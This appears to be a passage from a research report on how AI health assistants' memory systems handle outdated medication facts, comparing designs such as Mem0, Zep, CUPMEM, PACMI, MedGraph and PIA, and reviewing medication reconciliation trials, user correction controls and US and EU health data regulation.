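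Storing the two kinds of date separately helps when news arrives late. If she mentions in August that she stopped lisinopril in May, Graphiti can end the interval in May and still record that the information arrived in August. Anyone investigating the July schedule could then see that the system had not yet received this information.

Other systems also preserve superseded facts. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists several, including TOKI, which keeps them in audit records, and APEX-MEM, which stores everything and resolves changes only when a question arrives.

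A stale fact gets an end date only if the LLM detects the change, and test results suggest that it often doesn't. Zep, running on GPT-4o-mini, scored 6.0% on STALE. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti on 385 cases that required forgetting or replacing facts. Graphiti passed 24% of the cases with time-qualified facts, its best category, and 13% of those in which the update paraphrased the old fact. Its low scores may be partly due to the test's focus on exact wording, which Graphiti loses when it turns text into links.

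Favouring new information also fails when two sources disagree and nothing shows which is more recent. *MoM* (2026) tested this with 140 pairs of reports that placed the same object in different locations. Graphiti kept both reports as valid in only 10.7% of cases, and its answers matched the true location half the time, no better than chance. The system proposed in *MoM* marks such facts as contested. It flagged every conflict, and once a later check had resolved the conflict, it answered correctly in 97.9% of cases, compared with 39.3% for Graphiti. If the clinic's list and the user's profile disagreed about lisinopril, a contested entry would give a health assistant a reason to ask her.

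### Letting code choose the newest fact

Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, choose the current fact in two steps. An LLM lists every retrieved statement that matches the question, then a line of code picks the one with the highest number, which is the newest. They tested this with GPT-4o-mini on the benchmark of invented updates that Poikarayil's team also used.

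| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Longest history (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 67.2 | 61 |
| Model lists the matching statements, then picks one | 76.0 | 82 |
| Model lists the matching statements, then code picks one | 78.0 | 82 |

Using code to choose scored only 2.0 points higher on average than letting the model choose, and no higher in the longest history. Most of the improvement came from having the model list the matching statements first. Code still makes the rule exact and easy to inspect, which matters to anyone who has to explain why an assistant gave a particular dose.

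A rule that returns only the newest match suits a question with one current answer, such as the user's dose of lisinopril. But a pill schedule needs every medicine she takes, and the rule could return the prenatal vitamin she mentioned in June and drop the lisinopril. Asking about each drug separately would fix that, but it still wouldn't retrieve her pregnancy, because a pregnancy isn't a possible answer to a question about medicines.

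On LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, the rule gave no significant advantage. It got 26 of 45 right, compared with 29 for direct answers. One of the questions it missed asked for the previous state, and another required combining facts over a period. The rule would have the same trouble with a question like "What was I taking before I got pregnant?"

Code can also leave a conflict unresolved. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared a rule-based system that can do this with one that always accepts the latest entry. The rule-based system made 67.8% fewer wrong overwrites on one benchmark and 45.3% fewer on another, but it resolved fewer conflicts.

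### Working out what a new fact affects

In all the designs so far, the June message can leave the lisinopril note untouched. CUPMEM, which Chao and colleagues built alongside STALE, uses new information to re-examine old facts. It files facts under areas of the user's life. When a new session arrives, it looks for old facts in the areas the session directly concerns and in others it might affect. An LLM then decides whether to keep each fact, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current situation as unknown. When answering a question, the model may treat only facts still marked active as current.

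A search starting from pregnancy should reach her medicines. "Unknown" is correct for lisinopril, because nothing she has said shows whether she still takes it. In July, the model's input would include her pregnancy and the fact that her current blood-pressure medicine is unknown. This should stop the model from listing lisinopril as if nothing had changed, but it doesn't ensure that the model warns her.

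CUPMEM scored 68.0% on STALE, compared with 55.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best plain model in that test. Its advantage was largest on loaded questions, where it scored 78% for same-attribute conflicts and 75% for propagated ones, against Gemini's 30% and 14%. On requests for advice, such as the one for a pill schedule, CUPMEM scored 32% and 43%, below Gemini's 71% and 55%.

One likely reason is that a loaded question contains an outdated assumption that CUPMEM can block, whereas a request for advice requires the model to apply the new fact unprompted. CUPMEM also ran on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, which scored 11% and 1.5% on advice without it. CUPMEM therefore helped considerably, and a stronger model might close the gap with Gemini. But STALE doesn't test how often CUPMEM would retire a fact that is still true.

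PACMI follows recorded links between facts. The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which stored the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when a reason failed. PACMI gives each memory one of four states:

- active
- needs verification
- historical only
- superseded

When new information replaces a memory, that memory becomes superseded. Any claim it supported then needs verification, and any decision that used that claim becomes historical. If the woman told the assistant she had switched from lisinopril to labetalol, its old advice to avoid potassium-based salt substitutes would need verification, because it was based on her taking lisinopril.

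PACMI needs a stored fact to replace before it can update related notes. In January, nobody recorded that she was not pregnant, so the June message replaces nothing and the lisinopril note stays active. If the assistant had asked about pregnancy in January and linked her answer to the lisinopril note, PACMI would have correctly marked the note as needing verification after the June message.

In PACMI's test, people had supplied the links in advance. A system that had to build them from ordinary conversation would miss some. A drug database could provide the link between lisinopril and pregnancy, but not a personal link, such as the one between a patient's choice of drug and what she could afford.

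With the links supplied, PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the strongest alternative. Its accuracy fell to 83% without a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. When the researchers stopped changes from spreading along the links, errors rose only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case contained six old memories, so the model usually received the relevant ones anyway. PACMI needed 400 extra LLM calls over the whole test, while the other systems that update their memories needed 100.

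### Sending medicines and warnings with every question

MedGraph is designed to give the model the patient's medicines and safety warnings whatever she asks, not to determine in June whether lisinopril is still suitable.

MedGraph uses an LLM to extract dated facts from each session and label each with the person it describes. Facts of the same type about the same person and drug form a chain. A patient's three successive doses of lisinopril would form one chain, with the latest at the end, and her mother's lisinopril would have its own chain. Zhang and colleagues found that MedGraph wrongly assigned to the patient only 9 of 11,039 facts from conversations about other people.

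Every question comes with a profile that lists her current diagnoses and medicines, with their dates, and every safety fact on record, including allergies, contraindications and drug interactions. In July, the model would therefore read that lisinopril was active in January, even if her question didn't resemble that note.

The pregnancy is less certain to appear. MedGraph's published extraction instructions don't mention pregnancy, so the LLM might file it as a diagnosis, which belongs in the profile, or as a life event, which would stay outside the profile and reach the model only if retrieval selected it.

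MedGraph keeps a separate chain for each medicine, so if she says in August that her doctor has put her on labetalol, the new drug starts a new chain and lisinopril remains active until someone says that she has stopped it. MedGraph also orders each chain by when it recorded the entries, so if she mentioned in August that she had taken 5 mg the previous December, 5 mg could become her current dose.

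On MedMemoryBench, MedGraph averaged 51.9%, compared with 41.4% for similarity search, the best of the five other systems. Mem0 was tested in an older version that could overwrite facts, which hurt it on questions about dates, where it scored 36% and MedGraph 68%. Overwriting did little harm when only the latest value mattered. On those questions, Mem0 scored 63% and MedGraph 61%, a difference of two questions in 100. But when a smaller Qwen model built the memories and answered the questions, Mem0 scored 51% on the latest state and MedGraph 69%.

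One dated question was about a blood-pressure reading on 20 March. Mem0 got it wrong. MedGraph's blood-pressure chain didn't contain the reading, but the system had kept the original conversation and attached an excerpt from that day's emergency visit, which gave the reading as 160/95. A system that keeps only extracted notes can't recover a missing reading this way.

Much of MedGraph's advantage came from its short, dated notes. A simple keyword search scored 33.0% over whole conversations and 43.6% over the notes. The full system scored 51.9%, so searching the notes instead of the conversations achieved more than half of the total gain.

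As its designers intended, the profile supplied most of the safety facts that had been missing from the evidence. Among the 89 questions that the team could check, the evidence lacked a necessary safety fact for 49.4% without the profile and 1.1% with it. But accuracy on questions that depended on such facts rose only from 56.0% to 60.4%. The model often had the necessary fact and still gave an answer that the benchmark marked as wrong.

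### Clinical records and what users leave out

PIA (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a memory system that runs alongside a consumer health assistant, stores something closer to a medical chart. It has 23 types of record for what users report, each with its own fields. For example, a prescription record lists the drug, dose, frequency and active status, and a pregnancy record lists the status, week and due date. Every record also includes the user's own words, when the event happened if known, and when the user mentioned it. The LLM copies phrases such as "three days ago" without interpreting them, and fixed rules calculate the date.

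PIA also distinguishes a missed dose from a change of prescription. It records "I skipped my lisinopril this morning" as a missed dose, but changes the prescription when the user says "my doctor took me off lisinopril." A system that stores short notes could easily confuse the two and remove a medicine from the record because the user missed one dose.

For the July request, PIA could supply two records, an active lisinopril prescription and a pregnancy recorded in June. It might also have connected them already, because it updates a summary of the user, including medical constraints, whenever records change. The June message would trigger an update, and an LLM reading both records could note the danger a month before she asks for the schedule.

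That depends on PIA having stored the pregnancy. In tests on 20 synthetic users, PIA stored no statements it should have ignored, but it missed about 11% of those it should have stored. Yoon and colleagues don't compare PIA's accuracy with Mem0's or Zep's, and they couldn't publish results from real users for privacy reasons.

One lesson from operating PIA is that self-reported data are not missing at random, which means what people leave out differs systematically from what they report. In a pilot, eight of nine reported nights of sleep were bad, because users mention sleep when it goes wrong. Averaging those reports would make the user's sleep look worse than it was. PIA now records how many days the reports cover and treats the other days as missing. The users in the paper are synthetic, so the pilot result illustrates the bias but does not measure its size in real users.

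The same bias probably affects medicines. People have a reason to mention a tablet when it makes them cough, when they run out or when the dose changes. A rule that retired any medicine the user hadn't mentioned for six months would tend to remove those that were working well. The woman's silence about lisinopril since January is not evidence that she either stopped or continued taking it.

### The lisinopril case in each design

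The table gives the most likely outcome under each set of rules.

| Design | After January | After June | Evidence in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, 2025 version | "Takes lisinopril 10 mg daily" | Adds the pregnancy; could delete the lisinopril note | One or both notes |
| Mem0, 2026 version | The same note | Both notes | Both, if retrieval finds them |
| Zep | Lisinopril from January, no end date | Adds the pregnancy; lisinopril still has no end date | Date ranges for whichever facts retrieval finds |
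| Newest-wins rule | Numbered statement about lisinopril | Higher-numbered statement about the pregnancy | Lisinopril 10 mg, without the pregnancy |
| CUPMEM | Lisinopril, active | Pregnancy, active; current medicine unknown | She is pregnant and her medicine is unknown |
| PACMI | Lisinopril, active | Pregnancy, active; lisinopril needs verification only if a link exists | Both facts with their states |
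| MedGraph | Lisinopril chain, active in January | Separate record of the pregnancy | Lisinopril with its date; the pregnancy if filed as a diagnosis or retrieved |
| PIA | Active prescription with her own words | Pregnancy record, week 8 | Both records, perhaps with a warning in the summary |

CUPMEM is the only system designed to recheck the lisinopril record in June without a link prepared in advance, though PIA's summary might do so as well. The others rely on the model to recognize the danger in July, which may be enough for a well-known danger like this one if both facts are in its context. For an obscure interaction, or a store with thousands of notes, checking old facts when the new one arrives gives the system another chance to catch the problem. This check can also cause the system to retire a fact that is still true.

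### Safety facts that never expire

MedGraph can mark a medicine as stopped, but it never removes a safety fact, such as an allergy. Its instructions tell the LLM to extract too many safety facts rather than miss one. Keeping these facts permanently protects a user whose allergy came up once, years ago, from an update that overwrites or deletes it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MedGraph also keeps an allergy that a doctor has since ruled out.

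Suppose the woman has a penicillin allergy on record because of a childhood rash, and an allergist later finds that she tolerates the drug. The system would still send the allergy to the model with every question. It might store the allergist's finding as a test result, which would reach the model only when retrieval selected it. The assistant could keep steering her away from penicillin for the rest of her life, as a false allergy label in a medical chart does. If the LLM had misattributed her mother's allergy to her, that mistake would also be permanent.

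A simple comparison shows why deleting doubtful allergies is still a bad idea. Let *p* be the probability that the allergy is real, *H* the average harm of giving penicillin to someone who is allergic, and *h* the average harm of avoiding it unnecessarily. Deleting the entry is better only if

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *h*

About nine in ten penicillin allergy labels prove wrong, so *p* is roughly 0.1 before a test. At that value, deletion makes sense only if *H* is less than nine times *h*. A potentially fatal reaction puts *H* far above that limit, so the entry should stay even though it is probably false. A negative allergy test lowers *p* so much that deletion can become the better choice. MedGraph's rule is weak because it treats untested and disproved labels the same way.

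A better rule would keep the entry but let its status change. MedGraph already stores a status for medicines and diagnoses. If it did the same for allergies, the profile could read "penicillin allergy, reported in January, ruled out by an allergist in October", and the model would always get the correction along with the original claim. The system could require stronger evidence, such as a test result or a clinician's letter, to rule out an allergy than to record one. If a user only said "I think I've grown out of it", the warning would stay. An LLM would still have to recognise the evidence, and a mistake there could expose an allergic user to the drug.

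Other safety facts need different rules. A warning to avoid lisinopril during pregnancy should lapse when the pregnancy ends, or the assistant could still advise against the drug years later, when her doctor wants to restart it. A warning about an interaction between two medicines stops applying when she stops taking one of them, but applies again if she resumes it. PACMI's links could handle this better than deletion, because the warning would stay in the store and the system could reactivate it when the stopped drug returned to her list.

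## Checking remembered facts with the user: trials, product controls and legal rights

The assistant has to ask the woman whether she still takes lisinopril, because no update rule can determine that from a January note and a June remark. Hospital staff ask patients the same question during medication reconciliation, which involves comparing the recorded medicines with those the patient actually takes and correcting the list. Trials show that this makes lists more accurate, but it is much less clear that it prevents harm.

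### Trials of checking by clinicians

Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2019) tested software called RightRx in a trial of 3,491 patients at a Montreal health centre, reported in *Effect of an Electronic Medication Reconciliation Intervention on Adverse Drug Events*. Two hospital units used RightRx, and two carried on as usual. The software collected every drug that pharmacies had dispensed to the patient in the past three months and showed the list beside the hospital's own. Staff checked the pharmacy list with the patient. Before discharge, a doctor had to stop, continue or change each drug, and the hospital then faxed the changes and the reasons for them to the patient's regular doctors and pharmacies.

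Ceschi, Noseda and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Medication Reconciliation at Hospital Admission on 30-Day Returns to Hospital*, studied 1,702 patients at two Swiss hospitals who were at least 85, took more than ten medicines, or both. For about half, chosen at random, a pharmacy assistant compiled a new list from at least two sources, including an interview where possible, and a pharmacist compared it with the admitting doctor's list. *Evaluation of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation at county hospitals in China* made a similar comparison but did not assign patients at random.

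| Study | Patients with a discrepancy at discharge (checked / usual care) | What happened to patients within 30 days (checked / usual care) |
|---|---|---|
| Tamblyn and colleagues | 26.4% / 56.0% | Harmed by a drug: 4.6% / 4.0% |
| Ceschi and colleagues | Not compared | Unplanned return to hospital: 39.3% / 39.5% |
| *Evaluation of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation at county hospitals in China* | 65.7% / 79.8% | Readmitted: 9.6% / 10.4% |

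Both studies that compared discrepancies found significantly fewer after checking. None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant.

In the Montreal trial, the number of discrepancies on a patient's list did not significantly predict harm. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that many discrepancies are harmless, or that a pharmacist or family doctor corrected them in time. The number of changes to a patient's treatment predicted harm, and each new medicine raised the odds of harm by 9%. About 44% of patients failed to follow at least one of the changes, a problem that an accurate list cannot prevent. According to the team, the only reconciliation programmes that have reduced drug-related harm also had a pharmacist follow up with patients after discharge.

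These results don't rule out harm from wrong lists. The Montreal estimate is compatible with anything from a two-thirds reduction in the odds of harm to an increase of almost half. The trial randomized only four units, and the two groups had different kinds of surgical patients. In the Swiss trial, 496 of the 1,362 patients assigned to reconciliation never received it, and the analysis excluded them, which weakens the randomization. Returns to hospital are also an imprecise measure, because an 86-year-old may come back after a fall unrelated to her medicines.

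In the Swiss trial, each reconciliation took a median of 55 minutes, of which the interview took only 15. Staff spent the rest finding and comparing sources and reporting discrepancies to the doctor. An assistant with connected records could do much of the searching and comparing in seconds, then ask the patient only the questions that she alone can answer.

In the trial by Wright and colleagues, problem lists became more complete, but measured care again did not improve. Clinicians who saw prompts added 4.6 times as many diagnoses as those who did not, after adjustment for earlier habits. More than half of the diagnoses added after prompts were high cholesterol. Clinicians accepted 32.6% of the prompts about high cholesterol but only 9.3% of those about past heart attacks.

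### When patients check their own lists

Geisinger Health System in Pennsylvania sent patients with chronic conditions an online form before an appointment. The form showed their current medication list and asked what was wrong or missing. *Demonstrating the Effectiveness of Patient Feedback* (Dullabh, Sondheimer and colleagues, 2014) reports that patients returned 457 of 1,500 forms (30%). Patients asked for at least one change on 369 (89%) of the 414 forms analyzed. On most of these, they requested a different dose or frequency, with an average of 2.4 such requests per form.

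A pharmacist reviewed each form and tried to reach the patient. Pharmacists changed the record for 68% of the 107 forms sampled. They accepted 67% of the requested changes when they could speak to the patient and 51% when they could not. The pilot had no comparison group, and a pharmacist's agreement doesn't prove that the patient was right. But the figures suggest that patients supply many usable corrections along with some that a professional would question, and an assistant that saves every edit without review will accept both.

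Schnipper, Gandhi and colleagues tested a similar form in a randomized trial, *Effects of an online personal health record on medication accuracy and safety* (2012). About three weeks after a clinic visit, 42% of the average patient's medicines had an unexplained discrepancy, compared with 51% at practices without the form. Discrepancies that could have caused severe harm were also less common with the form, at about three per 100 patients compared with eight. This is the best evidence here that checking by patients might make them safer, although reviewers judged the harm a discrepancy could cause and did not count injuries. The comparison also included only patients who had filled in the form, who may keep better track of their medicines anyway.

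*The Use and Effects of Electronic Health Tools for Patient Self-Monitoring*, a systematic review, found three randomized trials that reported on reconciliation or changes to treatment, and only Schnipper's improved the detection of discrepancies. Giving patients access to their records may not help on its own. UConn Health's *Med Rec* summarises a study of 163 primary-care patients in which the recorded drug regimens were correct less often for users of a patient portal (54%) than for non-users (61%). Emailing doctors about the discrepancies had no effect.

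No published figure appears to exist for how often people review the facts a health assistant holds about them. Patient portals give only a rough idea. Geisinger's 30% response came after a direct invitation, and those who responded used the portal 2.3 times as often as the average user. In *Feasibility of Using Patient Portal to Enhance Patient Engagement and Patient-Generated Data*, 14% of respondents had used a hospital's app to update their allergies, though many may have had nothing to change. In a six-month trial, researchers gave 802 computer users aged 65 or over an online record for tracking their medicines. Of these, 55.2% used it, and 16.1% did so frequently.

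People are more willing to act on errors than these figures suggest, but most want a professional involved. When Lear and colleagues asked 445 users of the British portal what they would do about an error, 61.1% wanted to flag it for a health professional to correct and 20.4% (91 people) wanted to correct it themselves. Of those 91, 97% were comfortable correcting personal details, 64% medicine doses and 34% diagnoses. Native English speakers were more willing to flag or correct errors. Respondents were self-selected, and about two-thirds had a degree or professional qualification, so the general public may be less confident.

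Patients with the most to check may also be the least reliable at checking it. *Risk factors for clinically relevant deviations in patients’ medication lists* compared lists that patients kept online with a professional's reconciliation. The risk of errors was greatest for patients who took eight different medicines or whose pharmacy sorted their tablets into packets for each dose, so that they didn't need to know what each packet contained.

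### What ChatGPT lets a user correct

When a user first connects her health data, ChatGPT takes her through the lists in her health profile. According to OpenAI, she can confirm an entry from a synced record, mark a condition or medicine as no longer current, or add one that is missing. She can return to the lists later, but OpenAI describes no regular reminder to review them.

OpenAI's instructions don't mention a list for allergies, although one of its examples is finding a restaurant that accommodates an allergy. An outdated or false allergy could still affect an answer through a connected record or a memory. The user can correct the memory, but only the clinic can correct its own record.

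Edits to a ChatGPT profile don't reach the clinic. Geisinger had a pharmacist to review changes, but ChatGPT has none and can't pass edits to someone who could review them. Most people in Lear's survey wanted to report an error to a professional, which they would have to do separately.

The label "no longer current" also doesn't show whether a doctor stopped the drug or the patient decided not to take it. Slight, Berner and colleagues (2015), in *Meaningful Use of Electronic Health Records*, describe the same problem with "not taking" in clinical lists. If the woman stopped the drug herself, her high blood pressure may be untreated. An edit screen could settle this with a question about who stopped the drug and when.

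A removed medicine can also remain in old chats, even after the user disconnects the source. People who used the early version of Health have their earlier chats and files in a separate project with its own memories. Someone who returns to that project after updating her new profile could find advice based on a medicine she has stopped.

A connection can also fall out of date while it still appears in the account. When ChatGPT's access to a provider expires, the user has to reconnect. Until she does, later changes at the clinic presumably won't reach ChatGPT. She can check the sync status, but a recent sync doesn't mean the clinic's list is right.

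### When to ask again

An assistant could decide when to check a fact by comparing the risk of relying on it with the cost of asking. Let *p* be the probability that the fact has changed, *L* the loss from acting on it if it has, and *c* the cost of asking, including the user's time and annoyance. The assistant should ask if

*p* × *L* > *c*

If a fact changes at a steady rate of *r* times a year, the probability that it has changed at least once after *t* years is

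*p* = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

At a rate of 0.5 a year, the probability after six months is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. This rate is invented because there seems to be no measured yearly rate for the medicines people take at home. The table below shows how soon the assistant should ask at that rate, using losses that are also invented.

| Loss from acting on a changed fact, as a multiple of the cost of asking | Ask when the probability of change exceeds | Time since the last check |
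|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 17 months |
| 5 | 20% | 5 months |
| 10 | 10% | 2.5 months |
| 100 | 1% | 1 week |

The harm from a stale record depends on the question. An outdated lisinopril note does no harm in an answer about reading glasses but could do serious harm in a pill schedule. The assistant should therefore apply the rule for checking a fact when a question depends on it, rather than send reminders on fixed dates.

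The steady rate is also unrealistic, because changes cluster around events. Patients in the Montreal trial were taking an average of 7.9 medicines when they were admitted to hospital. By discharge, doctors had stopped an average of 1.6 of these and changed the dose of 0.7, so roughly three in ten entries in a record from admission would have been stale. They had also started four new medicines. These patients were on medical, heart surgery and chest surgery wards, so the numbers don't apply to every hospital stay. But an assistant that learns its user has been in hospital should check her medicines even if she confirmed them the week before.

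The lisinopril case shows a gap in the rule, which covers only the danger that the January note is out of date. In July, the greater danger is that the note is still true and the woman is taking the drug while pregnant. Under a better rule, the assistant would compare the expected loss from its best answer without asking with the expected loss once it knows, and ask if the difference outweighs the burden of asking. Here, her reply would change the advice either way, so the question is worth asking.

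Users may also tire of an assistant's questions, as clinicians tire of alerts. If they give a considered answer to only a fraction *q* of the questions, the expected benefit of asking falls to *q* × *p* × *L*. If *q* is one half, the risk must be twice as large to justify a question. More than 70% of Health users had already chosen to skip ChatGPT's permission prompts, so they may have limited patience for another kind of prompt.

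An assistant can ask less often by combining questions. If a user takes ten medicines and each has an independent 22% chance of having changed, there is a 92% chance that at least one has. A single question about the whole list would be worthwhile, and much less tiring than ten. But a user can more easily dismiss a combined question with a quick "yes", so a medicine that could cause serious harm should still get its own question that names the drug and dose. An assistant should also remember the answers. In the Boston version of the problem-list prompt, clinicians could record that a patient did not have the suggested condition, and the prompt then stopped appearing for that patient. Answers about medicines should be dated, since they will eventually become stale too.

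### Stating which records an answer used

An assistant could also show what it relied on and let the user object. Austria proposes a record coverage statement that would list the systems and dates searched and any categories of record the patient had excluded. It would accompany both answers and unprompted suggestions. In Austria's example, the assistant tells the user that its answer draws on medication and lab records from one health system between January 2024 and August 2026, that it did not use behavioural-health records, and that "other records may be missing".

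The proposal responds to a conflict between privacy and completeness. Patients may have good reason to withhold psychiatric or addiction records, but an assistant that doesn't know about a relevant drug can then give an answer that looks complete. The statement would also help a doctor whose patient brings in a chatbot's answer, by showing how much of the chart the assistant had used.

A date range would not show that an entry is stale. Austria's example also covers only connected records, and the woman's lisinopril comes from a memory. A line under her July schedule reading "Lisinopril 10 mg: you told me this on 14 January", with a button to correct it, would be more useful because she could check the fact without opening a menu.

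Users could still overlook such a line if it appeared under every answer, and it cannot show a fact that the assistant doesn't have. It would work best when the answer depends on only a few facts. Fowler's heart grade drew on ten years of watch data, which was too much for him to check from a short statement.

### Legal rights to correction

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) gives patients the right to see their medical records and request amendments. A provider normally has 60 days to respond and can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. If it refuses, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement. According to *Patients Play a Vital Role in Improving the Quality of Information*, a summary of the Geisinger pilot by the federal health IT office (ONC), most institutions do not actively ask patients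 for corrections. Dullabh and colleagues see online medication review as a way to make some corrections without a formal request.

HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them, so it usually doesn't cover consumer assistants. When a company handles patient data for a provider, HIPAA requires a contract called a business associate agreement, which OpenAI does not offer for Health. Austria quotes OpenAI's head of health as saying that "in the case of consumer products, HIPAA doesn't apply." The woman can therefore use HIPAA to ask her clinic to amend its list, but not to make OpenAI correct a memory.

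Some state laws fill part of this gap. California's general privacy law lets residents ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information, although it exempts some medical data. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires companies to get consent before they collect or share consumer health data. It also lets people have their data deleted, but gives them no separate right to have it corrected. A U.S. Senate committee advanced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act on July 30, 2026. Austria says the bill would extend privacy protections to consumer health apps but would not require the apps to show which records influenced an answer.

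The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to consumer companies as well as hospitals. It requires them to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data. People can demand that a company correct wrong data or fill in missing data, and the company normally has one month to respond. Health in ChatGPT is available only in the United States, but these duties cover what ChatGPT's ordinary memory stores about users in the EU.

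The GDPR duty to keep data accurate applies even if no one complains, which matters because most users won't notice a stale fact. But the GDPR sets no interval for checking a medicine list. Whether a note needs correcting may also depend on its wording. "Takes lisinopril" becomes inaccurate when the user stops, but "said on 14 January that she took lisinopril" remains true, so a company could argue that the second note needs no correction. An assistant that treats that note as current can still give dangerous advice.

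### Wellness software and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026) explains that the law excludes software that is solely for a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. This exclusion would cover an app that encourages people to go to bed earlier, but probably not an assistant that schedules someone's blood-pressure medicine.

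The FDA revised its policies on wellness products and clinical decision support on January 6, 2026. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the FDA will generally not enforce device rules against non-invasive wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure or blood glucose. The estimates must be for wellness only, pose no safety risk and not replace an authorised medical device. Law firms disagree about how much has changed. Foley's *Digital Health Policy* describes an intention to relax restrictions on low-risk products, while Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* says that neither update is a wholesale revision.

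The exemption for clinical decision support covers software that advises health professionals, not patients, so it doesn't settle the regulatory status of consumer assistants. That status depends largely on a product's intended use. OpenAI says that Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but a user can still ask it for a pill schedule.

On August 18, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on subjects including risk assessment and monitoring after release. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the discussion paper's approach of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. It also wants the FDA to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. In November,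 Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported that the agency had received hundreds of comments and still had to develop its policy.

An unprompted reminder to take lisinopril would rank higher on those two measures than an answer to a general question about blood pressure, because the assistant would act with less human input and an error could harm a fetus. If the FDA treated such an assistant as a device, its maker would also have to report injuries, which companies don't have to do when their products only provide information.
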